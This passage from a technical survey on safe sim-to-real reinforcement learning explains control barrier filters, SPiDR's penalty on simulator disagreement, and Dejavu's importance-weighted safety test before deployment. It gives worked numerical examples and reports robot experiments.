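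For tasks where the agent must never enter certain states, Queeney and colleagues suggest combining OTP with methods from control theory, such as a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the system is from danger. Before each action, a filter checks whether this margin would shrink too quickly and, if so, changes the action just enough to prevent this. Suppose the margin is the distance to the edge and may shrink by at most 10% per step. A cart 0.20 metres from the edge may then move at most 0.02 metres closer, so the filter weakens a push that would move it 0.05 metres closer. For a fast cart, the margin must also account for stopping distance.

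The filter has to predict what an action will do. If a lighter cart moves 20% further than predicted, the push that the filter allowed takes it 0.024 metres towards the edge instead of 0.02. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that such filters often need extra assumptions about the dynamics, which OTP was meant to avoid. Other methods learn a safety critic, or a recovery policy that takes over in dangerous states. These methods suit unknown dynamics better but depend on how well the agent has learned. Queeney and colleagues leave combining OTP with either approach to future work.

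### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Other methods aim for safe transfer without OTP's virtual transitions. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train an agent in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, make it robust there, and then transfer it to an environment with different dynamics. Their method therefore requires such a training environment. SPiDR also does the risky learning in simulation, and its developers tested it on physical robots.

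SPiDR trains the agent in many randomized simulators and raises the safety cost wherever their predictions disagree. For each state and action, several simulators predict the next state. The algorithm computes the variance of the predictions in each coordinate, adds these variances to get v(s, a), and replaces the safety cost by

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where λ sets the degree of caution. If three simulators predict cart positions of 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11 metres, the variance is about 0.000067. With λ = 3,000, the penalty is 0.2, so the step counts as a fifth of an unsafe step. The agent then has to keep the total of real and added safety costs within the budget.

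The accumulation bound implies that a penalty of γL/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between any simulator and the real system would guarantee safety, but nobody knows this distance before deployment. Under further assumptions, As and colleagues prove that disagreement among the simulators' predictions can replace this distance in the penalty. The state space must be bounded, the predictions must disagree to some extent everywhere, and the real dynamics must have a small Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average of the simulators. Their result still contains an error term that more simulators can't remove. For example, simulators that all leave out tyre slip can agree on a wrong prediction.

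As et al. tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy only in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the robot. SPiDR kept the average safety cost within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real machines. It also did worse at the car's task because the car often overshot its target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

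The robot's safety cost is 1 whenever a joint gets too close to the end of its range and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that the safety value has no jumps, so it doesn't strictly apply to this cost, and the evidence for SPiDR on the robot comes from the measurements. Five or ten runs can reveal a large violation but are too few to learn much about rare accidents.

"Zero-shot" safety also depends on λ. To choose it, As and colleagues first estimate the typical disagreement in simulation and pick a range of λ values that make the penalty about as large as the safety cost. They then test policies on the real machine, starting with the most cautious, and lower λ until the measured safety cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, and choosing such a value requires some knowledge of how accurate the simulator is.

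Several of their comparisons bear on simpler alternatives:

- Widening the range of simulators wasn't enough. In a simulated version of the car task, domain randomization stayed unsafe even after they expanded the throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, which no throttle setting could supply.
- Tightening the budget wasn't enough either. On the real car, training with a smaller budget reduced the safety cost but didn't bring it within the limit. With a training budget of zero, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met it.
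- RAMU, the method with random shifts, followed the Go1's commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

The RAMU result is a warning for OTP because both methods train in a single nominal environment. As and colleagues think that training this way, without domain randomization, is probably the main reason for RAMU's falls. They used RAMU's default settings and didn't combine it with randomized simulators, so better tuning might have helped. In their simulated tests on the Real-World RL Suite, which also supplied the OTP tasks, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well. Good results in that suite therefore don't ensure a method will work on a physical robot, and OTP has no published test on one.

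### Testing a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to its training procedure under stated assumptions. The guarantee doesn't confirm that a particular trained policy is safe on a particular machine. The paper's method, Dejavu, tests each new policy on data from the real system before the policy acts on it.

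The data come from an older policy that already operates safely. For every recorded action, the test divides the new policy's probability of choosing it by the old policy's. If the new policy chooses a hard push with a probability of 0.3 and the old one with 0.2, the ratio is 1.5. The product of the ratios up to each step is the weight for that step's safety cost. The weighted costs, averaged over many episodes, estimate the new policy's expected safety cost. Dejavu computes an upper confidence limit on this expected cost and deploys the policy only if the limit is within the budget.

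The simulator doesn't appear in this calculation, so its errors can't invalidate the test. A poor simulator produces candidate policies that fail more often or need more data to pass. Dejavu also divides a total allowed error probability among successive tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level no matter how many updates are made.

The main weakness is that the weights can grow very large. If a new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each action in a 1,000-step episode, the final weight is about 21,000, and a few episodes can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weights. The proof assumes that they never reach the cap, because capping them makes the estimated safety cost too low. In practice, training keeps each new policy close to the old one.

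Tangri and Calliess note that any training method can supply the candidate policies, including methods for robust constrained problems. An engineer could train a policy with OTP and use Dejavu to decide whether to deploy it, if the policy chooses actions at random, as OTP's does, and stays close enough to the old one. The test needs a safe policy already running on the real machine, and its result holds only while the machine's dynamics stay the same. If a joint wears out after the test, the engineer must again rely on the policy's robustness or collect new data.
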